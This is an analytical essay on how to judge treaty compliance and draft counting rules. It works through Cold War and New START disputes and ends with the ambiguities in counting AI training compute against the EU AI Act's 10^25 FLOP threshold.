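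A combat flight in 2025 does not strictly prove what the 9M729 could do in 2015, because Russia was free to enlarge the missile's tanks after August 2019. But it is much more likely that the missile had a banned range all along. Otherwise, Russia would have had to build a short-range missile, face years of accusations without letting anyone examine it, and then turn it into the weapon its accusers had described.

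The American accusation was therefore very probably right. Russia had little room for an honest misunderstanding, because under the treaty a cruise missile's range depended on its fuel, not on the length of its test flights, and Russian engineers knew how much fuel the missile carried. If Coats described the tests correctly, the Russians also chose a separate launcher for the long flights, which is hard to explain unless someone decided to use the exemption for naval missiles as cover.

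## How analysts separate disagreement from violation

The charge about the 9M729 held up because the INF Treaty defined a cruise missile's range clearly and later events supported the American account of the facts. Other accusations failed on one of those two points, although the accusers were often just as sure of them. An analyst can look for the weak point in a charge by asking six questions in order:

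1. What does the text require, and was it in force?
2. Do the parties agree on that reading?
3. What happened, and how large is the error in the measurement?
4. Does the act break the agreed reading, even after allowing for the error?
5. Was it deliberate?
6. Does it matter militarily?

If the answer to the second question is no, the parties disagree about what the treaty means, but a state can also invent such a disagreement to protect itself. The analyst therefore has to ask whether both readings are reasonable under the ordinary rules of treaty interpretation. If only one is reasonable, the act can be a violation even though the accused state denies it.

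### Why the order matters

An analyst who starts with a later question has to assume the answers to the earlier ones. States plan missiles and radars years ahead, so there is nearly always evidence that they acted deliberately, which makes it tempting to start with intent. The Soviet Union certainly meant to build the SS-19, but that was evidence of cheating only if the Interim Agreement banned the missile. In the dispute over nuclear tests, American officials compared Soviet yields with the 150-kiloton limit before they had worked out the error in their scale, and found a "likely violation" in tests that probably complied.

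Military importance is a poor starting point for judging whether a treaty was violated, since a weapon can be both legal and dangerous. The Soviet Union converted a dismantled Yankee-class missile submarine to carry long-range cruise missiles. In its February 1985 directive, the White House judged that this was "not a violation" but that the converted submarine was about as threatening as the original. The Krasnoyarsk radar was illegal, but Steven Miller argued in *SALT Shakers* that it did not appreciably affect American security on its own, partly because it could not cover the North Pole, the route American ICBMs would take.

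Some treaties make purpose part of the rule, as the ABM Treaty did when it exempted radars for tracking objects in space. The analyst then has to establish what the equipment was for before deciding whether it broke the treaty. Whether officials knew they were breaking it is still a separate question, which the analyst should leave until later.

### Miller's division of the disputes

Miller sorted the three main American charges of 1985 by cause. He blamed the Krasnoyarsk dispute on a defect in the treaty, because he thought Agreed Statement F contradicted Article VI by giving legal grounds for large radars in a country's interior. The SS-25 dispute was about facts. The encryption dispute arose because Soviet behaviour had obviously changed, but SALT II did not define how much encryption was too much.

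The division is useful because each kind of dispute needs a different remedy. Miller suggested that the SCC could repair the ABM Treaty by allowing each side exactly one large phased-array radar in its interior. Disputed facts call for more information, which helped settle the question of the Soviet launch-control silos in the 1970s. When a standard is undefined, the parties have to develop a shared practice, which Miller thought they could not do while Moscow refused to discuss SALT II in the SCC.

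In hindsight, the radar dispute was about facts, because both governments agreed on the rule and Soviet officials misrepresented the radar's purpose. Miller doubted the Soviet explanation but could not have known in 1985 what Soviet officials would later admit. His amendment would have closed the loophole but also let the Soviet Union keep a radar it had built illegally. Analysts may therefore have to reclassify a dispute as evidence arrives.

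### How much an observation can prove

Even when a treaty is clear, a suspicious observation may prove less than it seems to. Suppose an analyst believes, before any new evidence arrives, that there is a 10 per cent chance that a state is cheating. This starting probability is called the prior. A satellite then photographs something that is four times as likely to appear if the state is cheating as if there is an innocent cause. Under Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability, the analyst multiplies the odds of cheating by four:

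Prior odds: 10 ÷ 90 = 1/9

New odds: 1/9 × 4 = 4/9

Probability of cheating: 4 ÷ (4 + 9) ≈ 31 per cent

The photograph has made cheating about three times as likely, but an innocent cause is still more than twice as likely as cheating. Suppose 100 of 1,000 similar cases involve cheating. If the suspicious sign appears in 40 per cent of the cheating cases and 10 per cent of the innocent ones, it will appear in 40 cheating cases and 90 innocent ones. Cheating therefore accounts for 40 of the 130 sightings, or 31 per cent.

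A second observation of the same strength would raise the probability to 64 per cent, and four together would raise it to 97 per cent, but only if the observations were independent. The high estimates of Soviet test yields were not independent, because the same bias raised all of them. The result also depends on the prior probability: an analyst who began at 50 per cent would reach 80 per cent after one observation, so two honest analysts can look at the same photograph and disagree about whether the state is probably cheating.

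More sensor data cannot settle a dispute about what a treaty means. Any measurement of the SS-19 would have been equally likely whether or not Article II covered the missile, so a better one would not have changed the odds that the article applied. The relevant evidence was in the negotiating record. Defense Secretary James Schlesinger recognised the problem in 1975, when Senator Henry Jackson suggested that changes to Soviet ICBMs were a "clear violation". Perry quotes him as replying, "we can say there is violation of our interpretation of our unilateral statement", and Schlesinger added that he was not sure this bound the Soviets.

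Proof of a violation does not prove the motive, because the same act may be about as likely under several motives. For example, the late dismantling of Soviet launchers in 1976 fits slow work about as well as a deliberate test of American resolve. Only other evidence, such as Moscow's unprompted admission, can help distinguish between these explanations.

Some rules can also be broken through carelessness. The 1985 directive found that Soviet underground tests had violated the 1963 test ban by repeatedly releasing radioactive material that drifted across the country's borders. It cited a failure to take the necessary precautions, and the finding did not depend on whether the leaks were intended.

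### What the American grades measured

The Reagan administration expressed its confidence in words rather than numbers. The table compares the January 1984 fact sheet, published by the Reagan Library, with the findings of February 1985. The last column gives the main question each finding left open.

| Issue | January 1984 | February 1985 | Main open question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Krasnoyarsk radar | Almost certainly a violation | Violation | The radar's purpose |
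| SS-25 as a second new type | Probable violation | Violation | The weights of the SS-25 and SS-13 |
| SS-16 missiles at Plesetsk | Probable violation | Probable violation | Whether the missiles were in service |
| Nuclear tests above 150 kilotons | Likely violation | Likely violation | The yields |
| Encrypted telemetry | Violation | Violation | How much encryption the rule allowed |
| Testing air-defence and ABM equipment together | Not covered | Probable violation | What the tests involved |
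| Mobile ABM equipment | Not covered | Ambiguous | How mobile it was, and what counted as mobile |

Neither the fact sheet nor the directive defines these grades or assigns percentages to them. "Probable" and "likely" mean much the same in ordinary English, and the administration did not explain the difference. It chose "probable" for both the SS-25 and the SS-16, although it said it could not reach a definitive conclusion only about the SS-16. It chose "likely" for the nuclear tests, with almost the same reservations as for the SS-16.

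Most of the grades reflected doubt about facts. The administration raised its finding on the SS-25 after another year of flight tests, though the treaty had not changed. The radar's grade covered both fact and law, because the radar's purpose determined which rule applied. According to the directive, continued construction and the lack of a credible Soviet explanation had strengthened the American view of that purpose.

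The grades could omit doubt about the law, as the unqualified finding on encryption did. For mobile ABM equipment, however, the directive called the evidence "ambiguous" and found a "potential violation". The equipment apparently needed little site preparation, which left open both how easily crews could move it and how movable it had to be before the treaty's ban on mobile systems applied.

The finding on joint testing is the hardest to follow. The directive described the evidence as "insufficient fully to assess compliance", yet concluded that the Soviet Union "probably has violated" the ban. It relied partly on the many such incidents over a long period, which are relevant. But it also cited the Soviet failure to meet American concerns, which is weak evidence of what the equipment had been doing.

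Senator Symms, in *Letter from Steve Symms to the President*, asked Reagan to upgrade this finding to an unqualified violation. He argued that Soviet officials had admitted their air-defence missiles could also intercept ballistic missiles. Such an admission would have been important evidence of what the missiles could do but would not have established how the Soviets had tested them.

Analysts could avoid much of this confusion by stating their confidence in the facts and in the legal interpretation separately. Suppose they are 80 per cent sure that a missile exceeds a certain weight and 70 per cent sure that the treaty prohibits missiles of that weight. If the two judgements are independent, the chance of a violation is 56 per cent (0.8 × 0.7). Calling the violation "probable" would hide that the analysts are less sure of the law than of the missile's weight.

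### Errors of judgment

*Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (1999), by CIA veteran Richards Heuer, has separate chapters on biases in evaluating evidence and in perceiving cause and effect. Both kinds matter in compliance disputes. Outsiders see a missed deadline or an oddly placed building, but they rarely see the supply problems or quarrels between ministries behind it. Analysts may therefore mistake an accident or a shortcut for part of a deliberate plan. Even a deliberate violation can have a more ordinary motive than the accuser supposes, as was probably the case with the Krasnoyarsk radar.

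Analysts can also fit new evidence to a pattern they already believe in. In a 1987 directive, published by the State Department, the administration made five findings about Soviet missile-defence work. It found one violation and one probable violation, and judged the evidence for the other three ambiguous or insufficient. After each finding, it added that this and other activities suggested that the Soviet Union might be preparing a nationwide defence. In a sixth finding, it considered the activities together and reached the same conclusion. Weak signs can add up to a strong case if they are independent. But if analysts interpret each sign in light of a suspected plan and then use the signs as evidence for that plan, they count the suspicion twice.

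A long list of accusations can be good evidence that a state has broken some rule without being good evidence that it has broken any particular one. The *Letter to the President from Senate on Soviet Arms Control Violations* (1985) attached a list of 32 violations that the administration had reported or confirmed and 22 more violations or circumventions taken from the press. Suppose a list contains ten independent charges, each with a 31 per cent chance of being true. The chance that at least one is true is about 97 per cent, but each charge is still more likely to be false than true.

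Analysts may also assume that the other side reads a text as they do. Perry wrote that the United States apparently believed for a time that Moscow would honour the unilateral American statement on missile size. An accuser who makes this mistake will see the other side's conduct as a broken promise and may infer bad faith. The accuser should first check what the other side said during the negotiations.

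### Do structured methods help?

In the chapter *Analysis of Competing Hypotheses*, Heuer proposed a method of the same name to make analysts consider alternatives, and called it a "surprisingly effective, proven process". Analysts list the hypotheses across the top of a table and the evidence down the side, then mark how consistent each item is with each hypothesis. The hypothesis with the least evidence against it ranks first.

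A weakness of the ranking rule is that it leaves out the prior probability of each explanation. In the satellite example, an analyst might mark the photograph as inconsistent with an innocent cause and consistent with cheating. Cheating would then rank first, although its probability is only 31 per cent.

*The "analysis of competing hypotheses" in intelligence analysis* (Dhami, Belton and Mandel, 2019) reports a test of the method on 50 British intelligence analysts. Half were randomly assigned to receive a half-day of training and use the method, while the others worked as they liked. All of them had to judge which of four fictional tribes a captured man belonged to, given each tribe's share of the population and how common 12 characteristics were in each. By Bayes' rule, the right answer had a probability of 46 per cent, and the largest tribe came second with 31 per cent.

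| | Trained group | Untrained group |
|---|---|---|
| Chose the right tribe | 36% | 33% |
| Used the tribes' population shares | 12% | 52% |
| Considered which evidence best separated the hypotheses | 80% | 32% |
| Checked how sensitive the conclusion was to their assumptions | 60% | 4% |

The method made analysts more careful about the evidence but less likely to use the prior probabilities, and it did not noticeably improve their accuracy. The experiment was too small to rule out a modest benefit. Only five of the 25 trained analysts followed the rule of relying solely on evidence against each hypothesis, so the result is better evidence about the training than about the method when followed exactly.

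In *Coherence of probability judgments from uncertain evidence*, Karvetski and Mandel (2020) used vaguer evidence, closer to what analysts normally receive. They asked 227 Canadian graduates to judge whether suspects in six graffiti cases were gang members or street artists. The evidence included words such as "likely" and reports from informants of varying reliability. Participants first converted these terms into their own probabilities, which let the researchers check whether their later judgments were consistent. The group using Heuer's method did no better than the control group, and both groups changed their minds too little in light of the evidence.

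Karvetski and Mandel also describe an earlier experiment in which users of the method tended to treat two perfectly correlated clues as independent. An analyst who did this with the Soviet yield estimates would have counted the same bias again with every test.

In 2000, Robert Folker of the US Air Force compared the method with less formal approaches and found significant advantages, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Rethinking Intelligence Analysis* (2006). But Wilcox and Mandel (2024) examined six experiments in *Critical review of the Analysis of Competing Hypotheses technique* and concluded that the method as a whole had little or no benefit and might do harm, though parts of it might help. They advised intelligence agencies not to make the method compulsory. Mandel also took part in both of the experiments above, so much of the critical evidence comes from one circle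 of researchers.

Training in probability looks more promising. Karvetski and Mandel report that in an earlier study only 53 per cent of analysts consistently chose the hypothesis they had rated as more probable. After brief training with diagrams that divide imaginary cases into groups, much like the count of 1,000 situations above, 83 per cent did. This tested their consistency, not their accuracy. None of these experiments involved an arms treaty or tested an ordered list like the six questions, which is based on the history of the disputes.

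### The cost of too much charity

A patient analyst can also let real cheating pass. Perry pointed out that discovery may come too late to matter, because a state caught after developing and partly deploying a weapon might gain as much as one that completed deployment in secret. Such a state only needs to keep the evidence ambiguous until then. Miller thought many of the American charges were exaggerated, but he still insisted that the United States should reject the Soviet explanation of the Krasnoyarsk radar even if it was legally sound. Otherwise, he argued, the Soviet Union could build similar radars across the country and defeat the purpose of the ABM Treaty.

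This is a good argument for acting before the evidence is complete, but not for overstating what the evidence proves. A government can take precautions without declaring that the other side has violated a treaty. In the 1985 directive, for example, the administration told military planners to allow for "potential" Soviet noncompliance as well as violations it thought it had established.

How much precaution makes sense depends on how much harm each mistake would do. At a 31 per cent chance of cheating, a precaution is worth taking if missing real cheating would do more than 2.25 times as much harm as acting against an innocent state (9 ÷ 4). A private question or a request for a visit does so little harm if the state is innocent that it will usually pass this test. Leaving the treaty is much harder to justify at the same probability, because it also frees an innocent state from limits it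 was keeping.

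## Drafting rules that prevent definitional disputes

Treaty drafters can spare analysts some of these judgments by agreeing in advance which objects count and what evidence will settle the question. American and Soviet negotiators found several ways to do this in SALT II and START. Each had a drawback, usually a loss of accuracy or flexibility.

### Type rules

SALT II's negotiators classified launchers by how they had been used, because outsiders could not see what they were capable of. FAS's *Treaty on the Limitation of Strategic Offensive Arms* (1979), a copy of the treaty with its agreed statements, shows that a launcher that had contained or launched an ICBM counted as one developed and tested for ICBMs, as did every other launcher of the same type. A single observed launch could therefore classify hundreds of silos, and their owner could not argue that the rest were different inside.

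The negotiators applied the same rule to launchers for missiles with MIRVs. They also agreed to count every ICBM launcher around Derazhnya and Pervomaysk, two Soviet missile fields, towards the MIRV limits. The Soviet Union kept missiles with and without MIRVs in similar silos there, so missiles without MIRVs used up part of its MIRV allowance, but the two sides avoided an argument over what each silo held.

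A type rule also needs to define where one type ends and the next begins. The INF Treaty did not do this for launchers, so the United States and Russia could argue about Aegis Ashore. SALT II required new or converted launchers for MIRVed missiles to look different from other launchers, but it exempted construction programmes already under way.

### Visible differences between variants

The same airframe can serve as a bomber, a tanker or a submarine hunter. Under SALT II, all aircraft of a heavy bomber type counted as heavy bombers unless they had "functionally related observable differences", features visible to satellites that showed the aircraft could not do a heavy bomber's job. The Soviet Union promised to give its 31 Myasishchev tankers such features within six months of the treaty's entry into force.

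The treaty had a weaker test for existing heavy bombers. Those with long-range cruise missiles only had to look different from the outside than those without. The US Air Force later fitted the B-52Gs that carried cruise missiles with rounded fairings where the wings met the body. A fairing makes these aircraft easy to count, but an aircraft without one might still be able to carry the missiles. A missing bomb bay is much better evidence of what an aircraft can carry, though leaving out a bomb bay or adding one later costs more than changing a fairing.

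Under START, each side chose the distinguishing features of its own bombers. If the other side thought them insufficient, it could raise the matter in the treaty's Joint Compliance and Inspection Commission, according to the agreed statements published by FAS.

### Agreed statements, shared data and exhibitions

General definitions tend to catch a few objects that nobody meant to limit, so negotiators addressed them by name in agreed statements and common understandings. In SALT II they exempted the 177 old Atlas and Titan I launchers that the Soviet Union had asked about in 1975. They also addressed the Minuteman III, which the United States had tested with seven re-entry vehicles but deployed with no more than three. The general rule would have allowed seven, so the United States promised to stay at three.

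Such texts are precise but numerous. START had more than 35 agreed statements, one of which exempted three Soviet Bison aircraft that carried oversized cargo. They can also go out of date. SALT II exempted Tu-142 aircraft, submarine hunters related to the Tu-95 bomber, "in their current configuration". The Soviet Union could improve them for hunting submarines, but the text did not specify which changes would end the exemption.

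A shared database supplies the numbers that a definition needs. Under New START, each side declared its deployed warheads twice a year, including the total at each missile and submarine base. Inspectors could choose up to ten missiles a year at these bases and count the re-entry vehicles on each.

Russia stopped sending New START data in February 2023. The *Report to Congress on Implementation of the New START Treaty* concluded with high confidence that Russia had not gone far above the limits in 2024, but that it might at times have exceeded the 1,550-warhead limit by a small number. The two governments still agreed on what a deployed warhead was, but the United States could not count Russia's closely enough to tell whether it had stayed within the limit.

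Exhibitions can settle a doubt about one piece of equipment. During START inspections, Russia put a cover over the front of the SS-25, which made it hard to confirm that the missile carried only one re-entry vehicle. In February 2006 Russia demonstrated the cover to American inspectors, and both sides signed the measurements. The cover was 229 centimetres long, and its front ring was 134 centimetres across.

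The U.S. Department of Defense's *JCIC Coordinated Plenary Statement on Reentry Vehicle Inspections of SS-25 ICBMs* (2007) describes the procedure that followed. Inspectors would seal parts of the cover and measure it twice at each inspection. If the averages were within 5 per cent of the 2006 figures, they would record the warhead count as "indirectly confirmed". This was a laborious way to check one missile, but unlike Russia's 2019 display of the 9M729 canister, it gave both sides a standard for later inspections.

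### How START attributed warheads

START assigned a number of warheads to each missile type and counted every deployed missile of that type as carrying that number. For existing types, the two sides listed the numbers in a memorandum. For a new type, the number was the most re-entry vehicles it had been tested with. Under the text reproduced by Equipo Nizkor, if a missile in a test performed the maneuvers for releasing a re-entry vehicle without releasing one, that also counted as a release.

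A state could still test a large missile with few warheads and add more in a crisis. START therefore set a minimum for new types that carried one re-entry vehicle or had an existing design of front section for several:

Minimum number = 40 per cent of throw-weight ÷ weight of the lightest re-entry vehicle tested, rounded down

For a throw-weight of 1,200 kilograms and a lightest re-entry vehicle of 110 kilograms:

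0.4 × 1,200 = 480

480 ÷ 110 ≈ 4.36

The missile counts as carrying at least four warheads, even if its owner has only tested it with one. If the owner has tested it with six, it counts as carrying six. The formula uses less than half of the throw-weight, presumably because the missile also has to lift the mechanism that aims and releases the re-entry vehicles.

If the owner tests a re-entry vehicle of 75 kilograms on the same missile, the result is 6.4 and the minimum rises to six. With 100 such missiles deployed, that single test could add 200 warheads to the owner's count under START's limit of 6,000.

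The minimum is the nearest integer "smaller than" the formula's result, so a re-entry vehicle of exactly 120 kilograms, which gives exactly 4, oddly produces a minimum of three if the wording is read literally. The negotiators expected some designs not to fit the formula, so they left any "fundamentally new" front section to the joint commission and allowed each side no more than two new missile types with such a section.

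### Counting weapons that do not exist and missing ones that do

An attributed number can be far from the real one, and the negotiators knew it.

| Item | Warheads counted | Permitted load of long-range nuclear missiles |
|---|---|---|
| American bomber with nuclear cruise missiles, START (first 150) | 10 | 20 |
| Soviet bomber with nuclear cruise missiles, START (first 180) | 8 | 16 |
| American special-purpose submarine, START | 160 | None |
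| Heavy bomber, New START | 1 | No limit |

The United States could have up to two of these submarines, which were older missile boats modified for other work. The Soviet Union could ask twice a year to see each one's launch tubes open and empty. Each submarine counted as 16 launchers and 160 warheads against the US limits until the United States eliminated its tubes, so the Soviet Union did not have to worry about how quickly the United States could put missiles back.

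New START undercounted the weapons that bombers could carry. For missiles, it counted the re-entry vehicles actually on each one, but neither country kept nuclear weapons loaded on its bombers from day to day, so an actual count for bombers would have been zero. The negotiators therefore agreed to count each bomber as one warhead. In principle, 46 B-52Hs carrying 20 cruise missiles each would have counted as 46 warheads rather than 920.

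Counting the warheads actually loaded on each missile is more accurate than assigning a fixed number to each missile type, but it depends on inspection. If New START had used fixed numbers, the United States could have estimated the Russian total after 2023 by counting launchers from space, though it still could not have ruled out extra warheads on individual missiles.

### Designs that fall just outside a definition

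Clear wording lets weapon designers see exactly where the limit is. *Strategic Arms Control Beyond New START* (Evans, 2021), a Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory study, lists several resulting gaps in New START. The treaty defined a heavy bomber as a nuclear-capable aircraft with a range above 8,000 kilometres, or any aircraft with nuclear cruise missiles that could fly more than 600 kilometres. A shorter-range aircraft with a long-range nuclear ballistic missile met neither test. Russia's planned nuclear-powered torpedo, which could cross an ocean, was neither a ballistic missile nor a bomber.

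Rules based on missile type covered some weapons that do not follow a ballistic path. Russia's Avangard glides for much of its flight, but Russia launched it on the SS-19, which New START already counted as an ICBM. The treaty also counted any weapon carried on such a booster.

For everything else, either side could declare that the other had built a "new kind" of strategic weapon and ask to discuss it. The clause did not define "new kind" or require the talks to succeed, and by 2021 neither side had invoked it. Evans suggests that a treaty instead list the permitted weapons and ban all others, which he notes no earlier treaty did. That would close most gaps, but it would also ban harmless designs that nobody had thought of.

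### The case for leaving a term vague

Negotiators sometimes have to choose between a vague treaty and no treaty. The Soviet Union would not define a heavy missile in 1972, and in SALT II neither government would accept an exact limit on encryption. If Washington had insisted on that definition or an exact encryption limit, it might have lost the limits on launchers.

A deadline can also leave gaps in a treaty. Washington and Moscow negotiated START for about seven years but New START for less than one, because START was about to expire. Evans thinks the American negotiators may have tried to close some of New START's gaps but failed to get Russian consent in time. A government may also want a gap for its own use, and Evans advises the United States to close loopholes unless it plans to exploit them.

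This argument supports postponing questions about weapons that do not yet exist. SALT II postponed the question of which future bombers would count as heavy, leaving the SCC to agree on the criteria. The argument is weak when one side is already building a weapon that fits the gap, as the Soviet Union was with the SS-19, because the dispute then arises anyway a few years later, when the missiles are in their silos.

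### The 1997 line between theatre and strategic defence

The ABM Treaty limited defences against "strategic" ballistic missiles but not against shorter-range, or theatre, missiles. As Evans points out, it never defined the boundary between the two. The omission became urgent in the 1990s, when the United States was developing faster interceptors against theatre missiles and Russia feared that they might also stop long-range ones.

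In September 1997 the United States, Russia, Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine signed two agreed statements in New York. An interceptor that flew no faster than 3 kilometres per second was legal as long as nobody tested it against a target faster than 5 kilometres per second or with a range above 3,500 kilometres. The two target limits match fairly well, because a ballistic missile needs a speed of about 5 kilometres per second to fly 3,500 kilometres and about 7 to fly 10,000.

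Radars can measure these speeds, so the statement shifted the argument from capability to observable tests. The statement did not establish what an interceptor could do against a faster missile than those it had been tested on. START also drew the line differently, since a submarine-launched missile with a range of only 650 kilometres counted as strategic under that treaty.

The parties could not agree on a complete rule for interceptors faster than 3 kilometres per second. They applied the same limits to test targets and banned such interceptors in space, but left each government to judge whether its other fast systems complied. The statements therefore settled only the easier half of the dispute, because these other systems worried Russia most. Russia approved the statements in 2000, but the Clinton administration never sent them to the Senate. They had not entered into force when the United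 States left the treaty in 2002, so the dividing line was never tested in practice.

### The converted submarine tubes and bombers

New START required each side to have no more than 800 deployed and non-deployed launchers and heavy bombers by 5 February 2018. The United States met the limit exactly, partly by converting equipment so that it no longer counted. On 27 February, according to TASS, Russia's foreign ministry objected that the United States had unilaterally excluded 56 launchers for Trident II submarine missiles and 41 B-52H bombers whose conversion Russia could not confirm. Counting them all would have brought the American total to 897.

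The 56 launchers were four tubes on each of 14 submarines. The United States had removed the gas generators that push a missile out of the tube and bolted the covers shut. Crews could reverse both steps. The treaty's protocol offered several methods of conversion, including making the tube too small for any missile, and allowed a party to use any one of them. The text did not require the result to be permanent. The United States argued that Russian inspectors could check at any time that the tubes were still out of use.

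Russia relied on another provision, which required a party to convert equipment in a way the other could confirm. If the method was ambiguous, the converting party had to give a demonstration. But the protocol did not specify how convincing the demonstration had to be, or what would happen if the other side remained unconvinced. The drafters had left the methods flexible partly because Russia had complained about the expense of conversion under START.

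The bombers raised the same problem. FAS's *New Data Shows Detail About Final Phase of US New START Treaty* reports that the United States kept 66 nuclear bombers and converted the 41 B-52Hs to carry only conventional weapons. That conversion was also cheap to undo. The price given in *Air Force says restoring nukes on some B-52s would cost $4.5 million* (Albon, 2024) is trivial beside the cost of a new bomber.

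Russia also complained that the United States had left out four "training silos". The treaty counted only "full-scale" training launchers, and Washington replied that these silos could not launch a missile. Washington's reading is the more natural one, though the United States had reported the same silos under START.

The United States and Russia disagreed over how to interpret New START's conversion rules, and the public record does not establish a violation. The American reading was stronger because the protocol let each side choose its conversion method. Russia still had a reasonable complaint, because a right to confirm a conversion means little if the other side can ignore the result. When the Senate approved the treaty in 2010, it foresaw similar trouble with Russian conversions and required an annual report on any that remained ambiguous.

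The two governments never resolved the matter. The *Statement of the Ministry of Foreign Affairs of Russia* (2026) said that "illegitimate steps" by the United States under specific provisions had contributed to a material breach. It did not list the steps, but the conversions are an obvious candidate.

### After New START

New START expired on 5 February 2026. Russia had proposed in September 2025 that both sides keep to its numerical limits for at least another year. After the treaty expired, Russia's foreign ministry said that neither side was bound by any of its provisions. Lewis and Stein (2026), in *(Just Like) New START is Over*, mentioned a reported handshake deal to do nothing drastic for six months. According to the Arms Control Association's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026), Donald Trump turned down the Russian offer, and by December there were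 still no negotiations on a successor.

On 19 November 2026 Trump, Vladimir Putin and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen and announced a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. The Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026) reports that their statement set out no steps towards limits. No agreement in force has therefore replaced New START's definitions of what counts as a deployed warhead or a heavy bomber.

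The converted equipment still matters because the United States could return the 41 bombers and 56 tubes to nuclear service without building anything new. In July 2026 Russia's envoy in Geneva, Gennady Gatilov, said Washington had confirmed it was ready to re-equip some aircraft for nuclear weapons, the newspaper Rossiyskaya Gazeta reported. The Arms Control Association has proposed that the five main nuclear powers freeze the size of their nuclear forces while they negotiate. Even a freeze would need a rule for the converted bombers and tubes.

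## Undefined terms in limits on AI computing power

Anyone who limits AI computing power also has to define what counts toward the limit. No treaty in force contains such a limit, but several laws do, and researchers have drafted a treaty based on one. Most of these texts use training compute, the number of arithmetic operations it takes to train an AI model. The unit is the floating-point operation, or FLOP, which is usually one addition or multiplication.

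A language model contains billions of adjustable numbers called parameters. In pre-training, its developer adjusts them until the model predicts the next token, a word or part of a word, well across a large body of text. In post-training, the developer refines the model, often through reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and receives rewards for good answers. More computing power generally lets a developer train a larger model or use more text, so lawmakers treat computing power as a rough sign of what a model can do.

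The European Union's AI Act sets its threshold at 10^25 FLOP. The EU presumes that a general-purpose model above this threshold has "high-impact capabilities", and the model's provider must notify the European Commission within two weeks and then assess and reduce the risks. California's SB 53 (2025) imposes lighter duties above 10^26 FLOP. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty by researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), would ban training above 10^24 FLOP. The researchers limited the number of operations because operations are "relatively easy to define and measure", although they would have preferred to limit what the trained system can do.

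### One training run on both sides of 10^25

Operations are easier to define than capabilities, but two competent engineers can still count the same run differently. Take a dense model, one that uses all its parameters for every token, with 4 × 10^11 parameters and 4 × 10^12 training tokens. For each token, the model makes a prediction with about two operations per parameter. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more. With N parameters and D tokens, the total is:

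6 × N × D = 6 × (4 × 10^11) × (4 × 10^12) = 9.6 × 10^24 FLOP

While making a prediction, the chips produce intermediate results called activations, which they need again for the adjustment. Storing them all takes a great deal of memory, so engineers often discard them and calculate them a second time. If they do this for the whole model, they add two operations per parameter and token:

8 × N × D = 1.28 × 10^25 FLOP

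The first count is below the EU's threshold and the second is above it, although the model and its training data are the same.

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) settle this particular question. Providers need not count recomputed activations, so the correct figure is 9.6 × 10^24. But the guidelines also allow a second method of counting, based on hardware, in which the difference can return unnoticed:

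C = N × L × H × U

Here C is the compute, N is now the number of chips, L the time in seconds, H each chip's peak speed and U the share of that speed actually used. Suppose the developer trained the model for 23.4 days on 16,000 Nvidia H100 chips, each with a peak speed of 9.89 × 10^14 operations per second. If its engineers measure how busy the chips were, they might find a utilisation of 40 per cent, which gives a compute of 1.28 × 10^25 operations. But a quarter of that work was recomputation, which the guidelines exclude, so the engineers would have to use 30 per cent.

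The Commission also accepts estimates that are accurate, in the provider's best judgement, to within 30 per cent of the reported figure. A developer that reports 9.6 × 10^24 may therefore have used as much as 1.25 × 10^25 without misreporting. Any honest estimate between about 7.7 × 10^24 and the threshold could belong to a run that exceeded it, much as a legal Soviet test could look slightly too large on a seismogram.

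### What belongs in the total

Developers also use compute for work related to the main training run. Some train their models on synthetic data, which is text that another model has generated. Some use distillation, in which a small "student" model learns to imitate a larger "teacher", and some use a separate reward model to grade answers during reinforcement learning. The Commission's general rule is to count all compute that contributed to the model's capabilities, but it lists exceptions.

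| Use of compute | Counts towards the EU total? |
|---|---|
| Pre-training, fine-tuning and reinforcement learning | Yes |
| Generating private synthetic data, including discarded samples | Yes |
| Generating synthetic data that is publicly accessible | No |
| Training other models whose parameters the developer merges into this one | Yes |
| Training the teacher model in distillation | No |
| Training a reward model | No |
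| Exploratory research, failed data experiments and safety tests | No |

These choices can change whether a model crosses the threshold. If the developer in the example used a model of the same size to generate 10^12 tokens of synthetic data, it would add about 8 × 10^23 operations (2 × 4 × 10^11 × 10^12), raising the total to 1.04 × 10^25, just over the threshold. If the developer published the data, the total would fall back below the threshold. The Commission sensibly excludes public synthetic data because nobody may be able to tell it from other public text, but a developer close to the threshold could use the exception to stay under it.

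Distillation leaves a larger gap. A company could train a teacher model with 5 × 10^25 FLOP, keep it in-house, and sell a student model trained with 3 × 10^24. The student would be far below the threshold even though much of its ability came from the teacher. The company might not be trying to avoid the law, because small models are cheaper to run and distillation is a standard way to make them. Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies*, written with members of Google DeepMind's policy newsletter, cites an early student model that kept 97 per cent of its teacher's capabilities and needed only 3 per cent of the compute. It also notes that generating the teacher outputs that the student imitates takes additional compute. The Commission excludes the teacher's training, but its list does not mention these outputs, which resemble the private synthetic data that it does count.

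It is also unclear whether compute lost to failed runs counts toward a limit. Meta recorded 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days while training its Llama 3 model on 16,384 chips. After an interruption, engineers go back to the last saved copy and repeat the lost steps. The Commission counts all compute that directly contributes to changes in the parameters, and the lost steps did change them. But the engineers discarded those changes, so the steps contributed nothing to the finished model.

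Other texts count computing power differently. According to Epoch AI, the American executive order of 2023, which Donald Trump revoked in January 2025, did not include synthetic data. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025), a review of proposed treaties, notes a disagreement over whether thresholds should cover only pre-training or also post-training and the compute a model uses when it answers questions. Two governments could sign a limit of 10^25 FLOP and each believe the other had accepted its method of counting.

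The question matters more now than when the EU drafted its law. Pre-training then accounted for 90 to 99 per cent of training compute, by Epoch AI's estimate. Developers have since found that reinforcement learning can improve a model with far less compute. Epoch AI compares OpenAI's GPT-4o with o1, which was probably built on it using less than 10 per cent more compute. On a test of difficult science questions, GPT-4o scored 48 per cent and o1 scored 77 per cent.

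### One model or several

A limit on each model also depends on what counts as a single model. The European Commission treats a model as beginning with its large pre-training run and counts everything the same provider later does to it as part of the same model. This prevents a company from resetting the count of computing power by giving an update a new name.

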